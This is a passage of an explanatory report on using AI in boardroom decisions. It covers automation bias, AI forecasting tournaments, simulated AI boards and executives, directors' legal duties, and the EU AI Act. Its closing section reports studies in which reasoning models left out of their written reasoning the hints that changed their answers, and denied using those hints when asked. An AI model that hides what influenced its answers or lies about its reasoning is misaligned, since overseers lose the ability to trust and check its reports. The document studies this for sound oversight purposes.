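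An experiment can show whether people rely on AI too much only if it includes both good and bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, includes both. For each of ten aircraft, participants decide whether it is friendly or hostile, see a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and may then change their answer. The researchers randomise whether the recommendation is right. Participants trust the adviser too much if they give up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation, and too little if they keep a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation. The Nvidia experiment couldn't distinguish these errors because it had only one outcome.

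The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Directors are more accountable for their votes than participants in an experiment are for their forecasts, so the Nvidia result may overstate how easily a board would follow ChatGPT. But directors are also busier, and a chatbot's answer is most tempting to people who have no time to check it.

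### AI forecasters in 2026

The ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment had no access to current prices. Specialised AI forecasting systems now search the news, look up how often similar events have happened and combine estimates from several language models. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The gap narrowed faster than that projection might suggest. From January to April, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus could not distinguish the professionals' remaining lead from luck. Nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

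In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The article cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about four months. Telling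 the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

Cost may matter to boards as much as accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A large American company already buys scenarios for new regulation in its industry from Mantic, a British startup, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* describes another live test, in which leading AI models were significantly better than experienced people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers, warned in University of Michigan's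 *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* that the test covered one specific setting.

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, whereas a board usually wants to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The systems have presumably improved since, but the experts interviewed thought they were still behind superforecasters.

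Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a board about cause and effect. Haulage companies that buy cold stores may grow faster than those that don't, but only because growing companies have the money to buy them. An AI system could use this pattern to predict growth correctly at companies that buy cold stores, even if the purchases add nothing. The question of whether Penrose will earn back its cost within five years is conditional, causal and long-range, so the Metaculus Cup gives Calder's directors little evidence of how well an AI would answer it.

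### Why accuracy does not cure overconfidence

Even if AI forecasts become good on those questions too, a director could still be overconfident, meaning that she feels sure more often than she is right. Suppose she used to be right 60% of the time and felt 75% sure, and with an AI she is right 70% of the time but feels 95% sure. Her forecasts have improved, but the gap between her confidence and her accuracy has grown from 15 percentage points to 25. She might then borrow too much to pay for a deal, or set no money aside for the three cases in ten where it fails.

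Better advice can also lead people to check less. Suppose an adviser makes a serious error in 5% of its forecasts and the board catches 60% of those errors, so 2% of forecasts contain an uncaught error. A better adviser makes a serious error in only 3% of its forecasts, but the directors have come to trust it and catch just 10% of its errors. Now 2.7% of forecasts contain an uncaught error, so the board is worse off. These figures are invented, and a large enough gain in accuracy would leave the board better off even if it caught fewer errors. But the tournaments measure only the AI's errors, and a board also needs to know how many of them it catches.

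### Writing down a forecast first

One remedy is for each director to record a forecast before seeing the AI's. The strongest argument for this is that independent errors partly cancel out when forecasts are averaged. Suppose a director and an AI system each typically miss a figure by £10 million. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts will typically miss by about £7 million. If the director has seen the AI's figure first and moved towards it, their errors will be alike. With a correlation of 0.8, the average will still miss by about £9.5 million, so the second opinion adds almost nothing. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its spring tournament to stop the bots from copying them.

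The experimental evidence is encouraging but indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible ways to reduce automation bias. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think*, which tested three ways of making people think before they accept AI advice. One was to have them decide before seeing the recommendation. Taken together, the three methods made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But people still followed some wrong recommendations, and they tended to dislike the methods that worked best. The tasks were also simple choices about food, which are very different from a decision about a merger.

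In the Nvidia experiment, everyone in the ChatGPT group made a private forecast before consulting it, and their revised forecasts still rose by $5.11 on average. Writing down a number first evidently does not stop people from changing their minds for poor reasons, but it lets the board see how far they moved, and the chair can then ask what they learned that justified the change. At Calder, a director who went from 40% to 70% after reading the AI paper should be able to name something in it about the supermarket contract that changed her mind. If she can only say that the paper was thorough, the board should give more weight to her first figure.

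Written forecasts also let a board find out whose judgment to trust. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If the supermarket leaves Penrose, a director who gave that a 60% chance scores 0.16, and an AI that gave it 20% scores 0.64. One question is weak evidence and acquisitions are rare, so a board would learn faster by forecasting things that come up every few months, such as whether a project will finish on time or a large customer will renew.

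Private forecasts could also come out in a lawsuit, like the AI transcripts of board meetings that lawyers warn about. A director who gave a deal a 40% chance of success and then voted for it would have to explain why. She may have had a good reason, for instance that one success would have earned enough to cover several failures, and it would help her to have written that down too.

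## An AI board and human boards decide the same case

Executives in the Nvidia experiment had to give one number, but boards spend most of a meeting arguing about what to do. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and Yashneva, 2025) reports an experiment on that kind of discussion. Researchers from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania and INSEAD, a business school in France, gave the same business case to boards of human executives and to a board of AI agents. The AI board scored higher on almost every criterion.

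### How the AI board worked

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), an article for the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors, describes how six boards of executives and a seventh of AI chatbots had the same agenda for a two-hour meeting. The researchers kept a transcript.

The AI board was a multi-agent simulation, in which software runs several copies of a language model and passes messages between them. Each copy, or agent, has its own written instructions, such as to chair the meeting or speak for the finance department. The software gives an agent the discussion so far, adds its reply to the record and moves on to the next agent. An agent can use only its training and the text it is given, so a long meeting also needs a store of facts, proposals and decisions. The Wharton and INSEAD agents had a structured memory system, followed standard board procedure and interacted without human help.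 The assessors marked the chair's performance, so one of the agents presumably had that role.

Independent experts and AI systems assessed all the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how easily the company could implement the decision, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, a fair and inclusive process, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance. The human boards also assessed themselves. Stern reports the assessors' comments on three of these criteria.

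| Criterion | Human boards | AI board |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Hesitated and circled the options without settling on a strategy | Reached clear resolutions, with contingencies and next steps |
| Implementation | Rarely set concrete targets | Turned its main choices into actions that fitted the available resources |
| Use of facts | Engaged little with the papers sent out beforehand | Cited figures from the documents and reconciled discrepancies as it went |

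The assessors thought the AI board was weak on the "informal, interpersonal and cultural aspects of governance", such as building trust.

### What the assessors measured

None of the eight criteria measures whether the decision later proved right. Decision quality comes closest, but the remarks Stern quotes under that heading are about how clear and definite the decision was.

The transcript format probably favoured the AI board too. People in a room interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and nod instead of saying they agree, which makes a transcript hard to read. AI agents write in full sentences. One complaint about the human boards was that their discussions were "difficult to follow", though the people taking part may have found them easier to follow.

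Assessors could probably tell which transcript came from software, and AI assessors may prefer text that resembles their own. But both groups of assessors criticised the human boards for indecision, so bias among the AI assessors can't explain the whole result. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) isolates this kind of bias by having simulated boards vote on each proposal twice, with the same text labelled "AI-generated" once and "human-authored" once. Rewriting every transcript in one style before scoring would be a similar check here.

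There was also only one AI board. If it had been no better than the six human boards, it would have come first by luck about one time in seven. Its wins on several criteria are weaker evidence than they seem, because a board that uses facts well will usually also score well on depth. A wide margin would make luck a less likely explanation, and researchers can easily rerun an AI board to see how much its meetings vary.

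The executives risked nothing by skimming the papers, whereas shareholders or a regulator can sue a real director. The finding about preparation is still believable, because Star's directors had far more at stake and argued in court that nobody could absorb their board packs.

The quality of a discussion still matters in law. Courts applying the duty of care look mainly at how directors reached a decision, including whether they read the papers, asked about the figures and considered alternatives. The assessors praised the AI board for much the same things. If its transcript had come from human directors, it would have helped them defend their decision in court. But courts examine the process partly because they are badly placed to judge the decision itself, and a company also needs its decisions to be right.

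The researchers conclude that AI boards won't replace human ones but can already rehearse a discussion, stress-test options and reveal blind spots. Shekshnia told Stern that AI could work out more alternatives when management proposes only one option, or coach the chair by pointing out who has not yet spoken. Yakubovich warned that AI may keep making major mistakes and that one mistake can multiply quickly, so people have to be in the right places to catch it.

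At Calder, the company secretary could run an AI board on the Penrose papers a week before the vote and give the directors a list of the questions it raised. This would use the abilities the experiment tested without giving any weight to the AI board's verdict. But the AI board would miss the finance director's main evidence, because her conversation with a former colleague isn't in the papers.

The researchers predict that companies that bring AI into governance will outpace those that don't, but their experiment did not test this. They also cite a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% of whom believed that AI could give better counsel than at least one of their board members. That figure includes any chief executive who believed this about only one member of a ten-person board.

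### GPT-4o runs a car maker

The AI board decided one case and faced no consequences. In a 2024 University of Cambridge simulation, however, decisions carried over from one simulated year to the next, so bad ones had time to do damage. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), 344 people took part between February and July of that year, running virtual car makers in a game built on real data about prices, sales and shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

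heise online's *AI as boss* explains the rules. The players were students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each round offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, with no fixed winning formula. Players tried to raise their company's market value for as long as possible before a virtual board fired them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game, and the researchers compared it with the best two students and the best two managers.

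GPT-4o beat them on almost every measure and was especially good at designing attractive products while keeping costs down. But the virtual board fired it sooner than it fired any of the students. After its early successes, GPT-4o kept maximising growth and profit, and it could not adapt when the market slumped. The best students had grown more carefully and kept room to adapt. The bank managers made much the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board also fired them sooner than it fired the students.

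Business Insider reported that AI had outperformed human chief executives in most situations, but the human players were students and bank managers. The experiment compared GPT-4o with the best four of them, which was a harder test than comparing it with an average player. Two of the four people who wrote up the experiment worked for the firm that designed the game.

GPT-4o is an old model, so its early dismissal is poor evidence about current ones, but how it failed still matters to boards. A system can lead on most measures in most years and still be wrong in the year that decides whether the company survives, and a director who sees only its average performance would miss this.

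### Later tests of AI executives

Tests from 2026 suggest that AI still struggled to keep a company from running out of cash. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) made eleven language models the finance chief of a simulated company for 132 months. Each month, the model could close the books, try to raise capital or do nothing. Closing the books gave it an accurate picture of the company's finances, but meant it could not try to raise capital that month. New capital took between one and six months to arrive, so a model that waited until cash was short often acted too late. If the cash balance fell below zero, the run ended with a score of zero.

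Only 16% of the runs lasted the full eleven years. Bigger models did not reliably do better, and one with 9 billion parameters did much better than its counterpart with 397 billion. A board therefore can't assume that the largest or most expensive model is best for a long-range financial decision.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on a problem closer to the one directors face. The models had to move money between a company's business units after reading conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom had information the others lacked. Each plan was then scored using a fixed set of rules.

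The five models scored between 79 and 93 for producing a plan that obeyed the company's constraints, but only between 58 and 70 for judging how bold the plan should be. Much of the praise in the Wharton and INSEAD study was for structure and clear next steps, which are weak evidence of good judgment if language models can easily produce well-formed plans.

Dai and colleagues also found that models sometimes adopted one adviser's view and ignored the other three, so automating the final decision would not remove the problem of deference. The models that engaged more with the conflicting advice tended to act less decisively, which is close to what the assessors disliked about the human boards. But these were mostly small or old models, and each ran only once on each of 13 scenarios. Two of the weaker models got their best scores on the hardest scenarios, which may be noise. The researchers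 also decided in advance which kinds of plan were acceptable, so this test did not measure whether decisions proved right either.

Some researchers have tried AI in real executive meetings. Stadler and Reeves, in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, describe a year of work with one company's executive team while it was making several strategic moves. They concluded that AI was valuable to the team because it differed from the people on it. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, report similar lessons from a study at Giesswein, an Austrian company. There, AI helped most by interrupting habitual thinking and slowing decisions enough for people to reflect. Its usefulness also depended on executives who would question its answers. A study of one company without a comparison group can't show that the decisions improved, but an adviser that differs from the others is useful for a simple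 mathematical reason.

### When the AI and management disagree

Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy a company, and half of such deals turn out to be good. An AI system is right 85% of the time and management 75%. Each is as accurate on good deals as on bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Management right | Management wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 63.75% | 21.25% |
| **AI wrong** | 11.25% | 3.75% |

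The AI and management disagree in 32.5% of cases. In those cases the AI is right about 65% of the time (0.2125 ÷ 0.325), compared with its usual 85%, because management's objection is evidence that the AI is wrong. A director who answers an objection by citing the AI's 85% record therefore overstates how likely the AI is to be right.

Whether to follow the AI then depends on the stakes. If it recommends a deal that management opposes, the expected gain is about 65% of the possible gain minus about 35% of the possible loss. This is positive only if the possible loss is less than about 1.9 times the possible gain (0.2125 ÷ 0.1125). Suppose a good deal would earn £20 million and a bad one would lose £50 million. Following the AI would lose about £4.2 million on average, even though the AI is more likely to be right than management. If management wants a deal and the AI opposes it, the deal has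 about a 35% chance of being good. It is still worth doing if the possible gain is more than about 1.9 times the possible loss.

The result also depends on the assumption that half of all such deals are good. If only 30% are, a deal that the AI recommends and management opposes has about a 45% chance of being good. A board that knows most acquisitions of this type disappoint should start from the 30% figure.

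When the AI and management agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.6375 ÷ 0.675), provided management reached its view independently. If managers simply copied the AI, their agreement adds nothing and the chance of being right stays at 85%. This difference has a large effect on how much a board can risk. At 94%, a deal is worth doing even if the possible loss is 17 times the possible gain, while at 85% the limit is less than six times.

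Provenance disclosure would tell the board whether managers had used AI, and so help it decide which figure applies. Copying may well be common. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than from colleagues or friends, though SAP sells AI products. Even managers who never consult the AI may share its mistakes if both rely on the same sales forecast.

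The table also shows that the AI is wrong in 15% of all cases, and that three-quarters of those mistakes fall in the third of cases where management disagrees with it. A board that can investigate only some decisions closely should start with those disagreements. If it finds the reason for one, such as the supermarket contract at Penrose, it no longer has to choose between two percentages.

Few boards will know how often their own AI and management are right. Over 20 decisions, an AI that is right 85% of the time would be right 17 times on average, and management that is right 75% of the time would be right 15 times. Management would still do at least as well as the AI, by luck, in a little over a quarter of such sets of 20. Twenty acquisitions is more than many boards approve in a decade, and by then the supplier will have replaced the model several times. More frequent decisions, such as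 approving smaller projects, would produce a usable record sooner, but an AI that is good at those may not be good at judging acquisitions.

### May a board ignore a better adviser?

If a board knew that the AI was better, ignoring it would be expensive. When a good deal gains £20 million and a bad one loses the same amount, a board would make an average of £5 million per proposal by always following management and £7 million by always following the AI. Few companies would give up an extra £2 million per proposal to avoid the cost of asking a second adviser.

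Several legal scholars think the law is moving towards requiring directors to consult AI. According to Bell, Andrew Godwin broadly agreed in a 2023 chapter. Godwin suggests that using AI is likely to help directors show that they rationally believed a decision was in the company's interests, though he also advises them to be cautious. Bell quotes Florian Möslein, who thinks directors may come to need an AI's predictions before they count as properly informed.

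In Patrick O'Malley's version, which is the broadest, courts ask whether the board used every AI tool that could have helped. Under Delaware law, directors should inform themselves of all the material facts they can reasonably obtain. O'Malley argues that AI lets them obtain many more facts, including the true value of an acquisition target, the cost of a possible cyberattack and the prospects of a new drug.

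Helleringer and Möslein develop the idea into an "AI judgment rule". In their view, courts may stop treating a decision made without AI as reasonably informed, and a director who makes one could lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Courts would normally expect directors to compare their strategy with an AI's prediction, and might even expect them to use AI to correct their own biases, such as looking only for evidence that supports a view they already hold. German law, for example, requires management board members to decide on the basis of "appropriate information", and Helleringer and Möslein doubt that a company can meet this standard today without digital tools.

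The duty they describe does not require directors to exhaust every source, and directors may weigh the cost of more information against its benefit. A Delaware court held in 1989 that how much information it is prudent to have is itself a business judgment. Helleringer and Möslein add that courts will still check how directors weighed cost against benefit. As AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, cost becomes a weaker excuse for not using it.

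Some of their evidence is weak. They write that there is "little doubt" that AI can provide better information than human expertise alone, and their main example is Coca-Cola, which reported a 189% rise in sales from marketing based on data and AI. A company's own figure for its marketing is little evidence that an AI would help its directors choose between two mergers.

They also acknowledge that AI may not help with some decisions. Predictions need relevant past cases, and a board facing an unprecedented political crisis may have none. Even for a decision as common as hiring an executive, they report that about 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. They also cite experiments in which people combined AI advice poorly with their own reasoning and tended to rely on it completely, especially when a question involved many numbers. A duty to consult AI could produce directors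 who appear better informed but think less about the decision, and who may also be too sure of the result.

Bell replies that the test is whether a board has "sufficient and reliable information", not whether it has consulted every digital source. But he suggests that directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have used appropriate AI programs, as far as necessary, to support or check their view. He suggests this especially for decisions that involve analysing large volumes of data.

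The two sides therefore partly agree. Helleringer and Möslein don't require a board to consult everything, and Bell accepts that some decisions may call for AI. They differ mainly on the starting point. Under the AI judgment rule, directors who decided without AI would have to justify that choice. Under Bell's test, a court would first look at the information the directors did have, and not using AI would matter only if it left a gap in that information.

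Bell's test fits the present evidence better, mainly because of the word "reliable". A second opinion from a system with an unknown record gives a board more information but may not make it better informed. The Wharton and INSEAD experiment shows that an AI board can hold an orderly and well-documented discussion, but not that its decisions are right more often. But if a board has tested a system on many comparable decisions and found it better than management, leaving the system out of the next similar decision would be hard to justify under either test.

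Locke and Bird warned in 2020 that directors who refuse to use AI because they can't judge its workings independently may fail to act in the company's best interests, while those who use it may be relying on something they can't assess. A duty to consult AI would be easier to accept if directors remained free to disagree with it. A board could ask an AI system about Penrose, read its reasons and reject them because the finance director has information about the supermarket that the system lacks. The board would then have informed itself and still made its own decision.

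A broad duty to consult AI would also be hard for courts to apply fairly. After a deal fails, the people suing can give the old board papers to a newer model and ask whether the deal was wise. That model may have been trained on reports of the failure. They can also keep asking until one answer contains a clear warning. A fair test would use a model that was available at the time, the information the board had, and a question the directors might reasonably have asked. Reconstructing this several years later may be impossible, particularly if the supplier has withdrawn the model. A board that did consult an AI can avoid some of this argument by keeping the question, the dated answer and a note of why the board agreed or disagreed.

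## European rules on explanation and what directors need to understand

A board that keeps an AI system's answer and a note of why it agreed still has to decide how much of the system's reasoning it needs to understand. The European Union has detailed rules on the related question of what companies must explain about AI systems that judge people. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. The duties on explanation and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are either components of products that already need safety approval or systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education, migration and deciding whether a person can have credit.

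### What the AI Act requires

Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the instructions for use to state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and how that was measured, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act does not ban opaque systems.

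The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat this as an attempt to use law to de-bias human oversight. The attempt is modest, because people who know about a bias can still have it.

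The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. They must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers who control the input data must ensure it is relevant and representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when they use one to make, or help make, decisions about them.

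The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only Annex III systems (except those for critical infrastructure) and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for the article. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that without this right, people refused credit, insurance or a job can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because data protection law already contains a similar one.

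### The new dates

Companies do not have to comply with Articles 13, 14 and 26 yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 because late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products.

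Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation, may be an exception. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Its original start date of 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*) therefore seems to stand. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Until a court decides, a rejected applicant would do better to rely on data protection law.

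The amendment also softened the one duty that might cover a director's use of a chatbot. Article 4 used to require all providers and deployers, whatever the system's risk, to ensure that staff and others who used AI on their behalf knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to help those people develop that knowledge. A non-executive who summarises board papers with the company's AI tool probably counts as someone using AI on its behalf, so the company should offer her some training.

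### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit inadequate. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the customer was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what that meant in practice.

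In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The person assessed must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A customer might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

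This ruling already applies, unlike most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but companies can't easily avoid it by having an employee approve the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

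### Strategic advice falls outside the rules

None of this would cover the Penrose forecast, even if Calder operated in the EU. Annex III does not mention acquisitions or corporate strategy, and a forecast about a company is not a decision about a person. The 300 people at the depot would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of how the model had counted their jobs as a saving, though laws on mass redundancies might require Calder to consult them. The Act would protect workers more if Calder used an AI system to choose which of them to dismiss. That would be a high-risk use, and each person dismissed could ask for an explanation.

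If a bank's directors approve an AI system for deciding on personal loans, the EU AI Act requires the supplier to state how accurate the system is and the bank to appoint competent people to oversee it, and rejected borrowers can demand explanations. The Act gives the same directors nothing comparable when they consider an AI forecast about buying a rival bank, although the purchase may put the whole bank at risk.

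The Act covers directors' own use of AI when they choose people. A committee that has an AI system rank candidates for chief executive is using it for recruitment, which Annex III covers. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) single out executive appointments as a use that exposes directors more directly to scrutiny. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically exempt. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the heavier duties of a provider. It is unclear whether spending a few hours asking a chatbot about candidates would count as such a change.

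### Montagnani and Passador on when directors deserve protection

Montagnani and Passador, law professors at Bocconi University in Milan, accept that the Act does not regulate boards, but argue that it draws attention to a weakness in courts' reason for trusting directors. Judges leave business decisions alone because they assume that directors, even when wrong, mainly made those decisions themselves. That assumption becomes doubtful when an opaque system that the directors neither understand nor question shapes a decision. They conclude that the business judgment rule should keep protecting directors only where AI informs their judgment and does not replace it.

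*Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the AI Act*, a summary by Passador and Montagnani on an Oxford University law blog, reserves legal protection for directors who, among other things, "document the rationale for relying on machine-generated insights". Their longer paper suggests keeping records of the board's deliberation, rules for dealing with odd outputs, and notes of any disagreement with the AI. The summary describes AI due care and AI loyalty oversight as "novel" duties, while the paper presents them as ways of reading existing duties. The paper's version is easier to defend, because the AI Act is not addressed to directors and is therefore a weak basis for giving them new duties.

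Few boards will have considered that an AI system could help a director breach his duty of loyalty. For example, a director might secretly own a stake in the supplier of the system his board uses to recommend acquisitions. If the training data favour targets that suit his interest, he could profit without ever arguing for a deal. Montagnani and Passador would have directors disclose any influence over the board's AI systems, or any benefit from them, just as they disclose a stake in a company on the other side of a deal. They compare the problem to Delaware cases in which courts criticised boards for relying on bankers with conflicts of interest.

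Their account makes the Act seem more relevant to boardroom strategy than it is. They list strategic risk management as a high-risk use, but Annex III has no such category. They also imply that every high-risk system needs a fundamental rights assessment before use. Article 27 (they cite Article 29) requires this only of public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems.

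Langenbucher, who would let boards use black-box AI, also starts from the idea that the law trusts board members because it expects them to take full responsibility for their decisions. Her position fits better with how boards already rely on human experts. But a post on the Oxford Law Blogs about Italian law points out that a director can hardly claim to be adequately informed if she cannot question the inputs to her decision.

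### When documentation becomes a ritual

Montagnani and Passador raise the main objection to keeping more records, which is that checklists and audit trails can satisfy a regulator while the system stays as opaque as before. They call these "rituals of verification", a phrase from *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Digital Governance After the AI Act* (2026) similarly mentions boards drifting into "artificial intelligence theater". Yet much of Montagnani and Passador's own remedy would produce more records. If courts reward directors who have a written rationale, lawyers will make sure that one exists, and a language model can write a convincing one, including for a decision to rely on a language model.

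Records of a board's decisions are better evidence of judgment if they show that directors sometimes disagreed with the AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system is wrong in 15% of its recommendations and the directors catch half of its mistakes. They would overrule it about 7.5% of the time, and the chance of their never overruling it in 40 decisions would be only about 4% (0.925⁴⁰). A board with 40 well-written rationales and no disagreements should therefore suspect that nobody is checking the recommendations.

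What the board writes down also matters. In a scenario that Montagnani and Passador describe, a system gradually moves a company's staff out of rural areas because doing so improves its efficiency measures. Profits rise and the board is pleased. Months later, when a parliamentary inquiry exposes the pattern, the directors can't reconstruct how the system's parameters were set or what values they reflected. A page on the system's goal and who was likely to lose out, written before the company switched it on, would have been more useful than a folder of sign-offs.

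### Four things called an explanation

A director who asks for an explanation of an AI recommendation could want to know how the model works, which inputs drove the output, what reasons the model generated for it, or how well the model has performed. A supplier can easily answer one of these questions when the director meant another.

| Explanation | At Calder | What a director can do with it | Nearest European rule |
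|---|---|---|---|
| How the model works | The forecasting formula, or the language model's billions of parameters | Read a short formula and see what it leaves out, but do nothing with the parameters | The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which held that an algorithm alone is not enough |
| Which inputs drove the output | The low price added eight points to the forecast | See whether the supermarket counted, and ask for a rerun without it | The Dun & Bradstreet ruling |
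| The reasons the model states | "Penrose fills a gap in Calder's network" | Check the statement as a claim about Penrose | None |
| Evidence that the model performs well | Its results on past deals | Judge how far to trust the 70% | Article 13 |

At Calder, the inputs are the most useful place to start. If 55% of all past acquisitions earned back their cost, analysts can divide the 15-point gap between that figure and Penrose's 70% among the variables. The low price might account for eight points, Penrose's similarity to Calder's business for five and its low debt for four, while its size takes two away. Different methods divide the gap differently, so directors shouldn't rely on the exact points. But the finance director would notice at once that nothing about customers is on the list, which means the model took no account of how heavily Penrose depends on the supermarket.

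The board can then borrow the Court of Justice's suggestion for credit applicants and ask how different data would change the result. If the analysts take out the supermarket's revenue and the forecast falls from 70% to 20%, the directors know how much the deal depends on one contract. The rerun shows how the model responds, which may differ from what would happen to Penrose, but the directors can use it without knowing how the model works.

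Evidence of the model's past performance helps directors decide how much weight to give the 70%. Perhaps the analysts held back 40 deals for testing, all of which the model gave about a 70% chance, and 28 of them paid off. That matches the forecast, although with only 40 deals the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%. If only five of the 40 targets relied on one customer as much as Penrose does, and two of those five paid off, the model's overall record is poor evidence about this purchase. Article 13 would give the board a good list of questions about accuracy, data and known weaknesses. The Act doesn't require suppliers of strategy software to answer them, but a board can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't.

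The model's stated reasons cause more confusion, because a director can take them in two ways. If the AI paper says it recommends the deal because Penrose's contracts renew automatically, she can take that as a claim about the contracts and check it by reading them, whether or not the renewals influenced the recommendation. But she may also take it as an account of what led the model to recommend the deal, which is much harder to check.

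### Whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced it

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time, and that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is complete.

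Asking a model directly what it relied on may not help. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, extended Anthropic's test by asking models to reflect on unusual content in the prompt. The models denied relying on the hints even when the experiment showed they had used them.

The research group METR reached a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a study of chain of thought (CoT), the steps a model writes before it answers. METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to benefit, and the written steps then almost always revealed the hints. A director may therefore learn something from the steps of a long calculation. She will learn less about whether a line in the prompt saying that the chief executive wants the deal influenced the answer, because a model can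 follow a cue that simple without writing anything about it.

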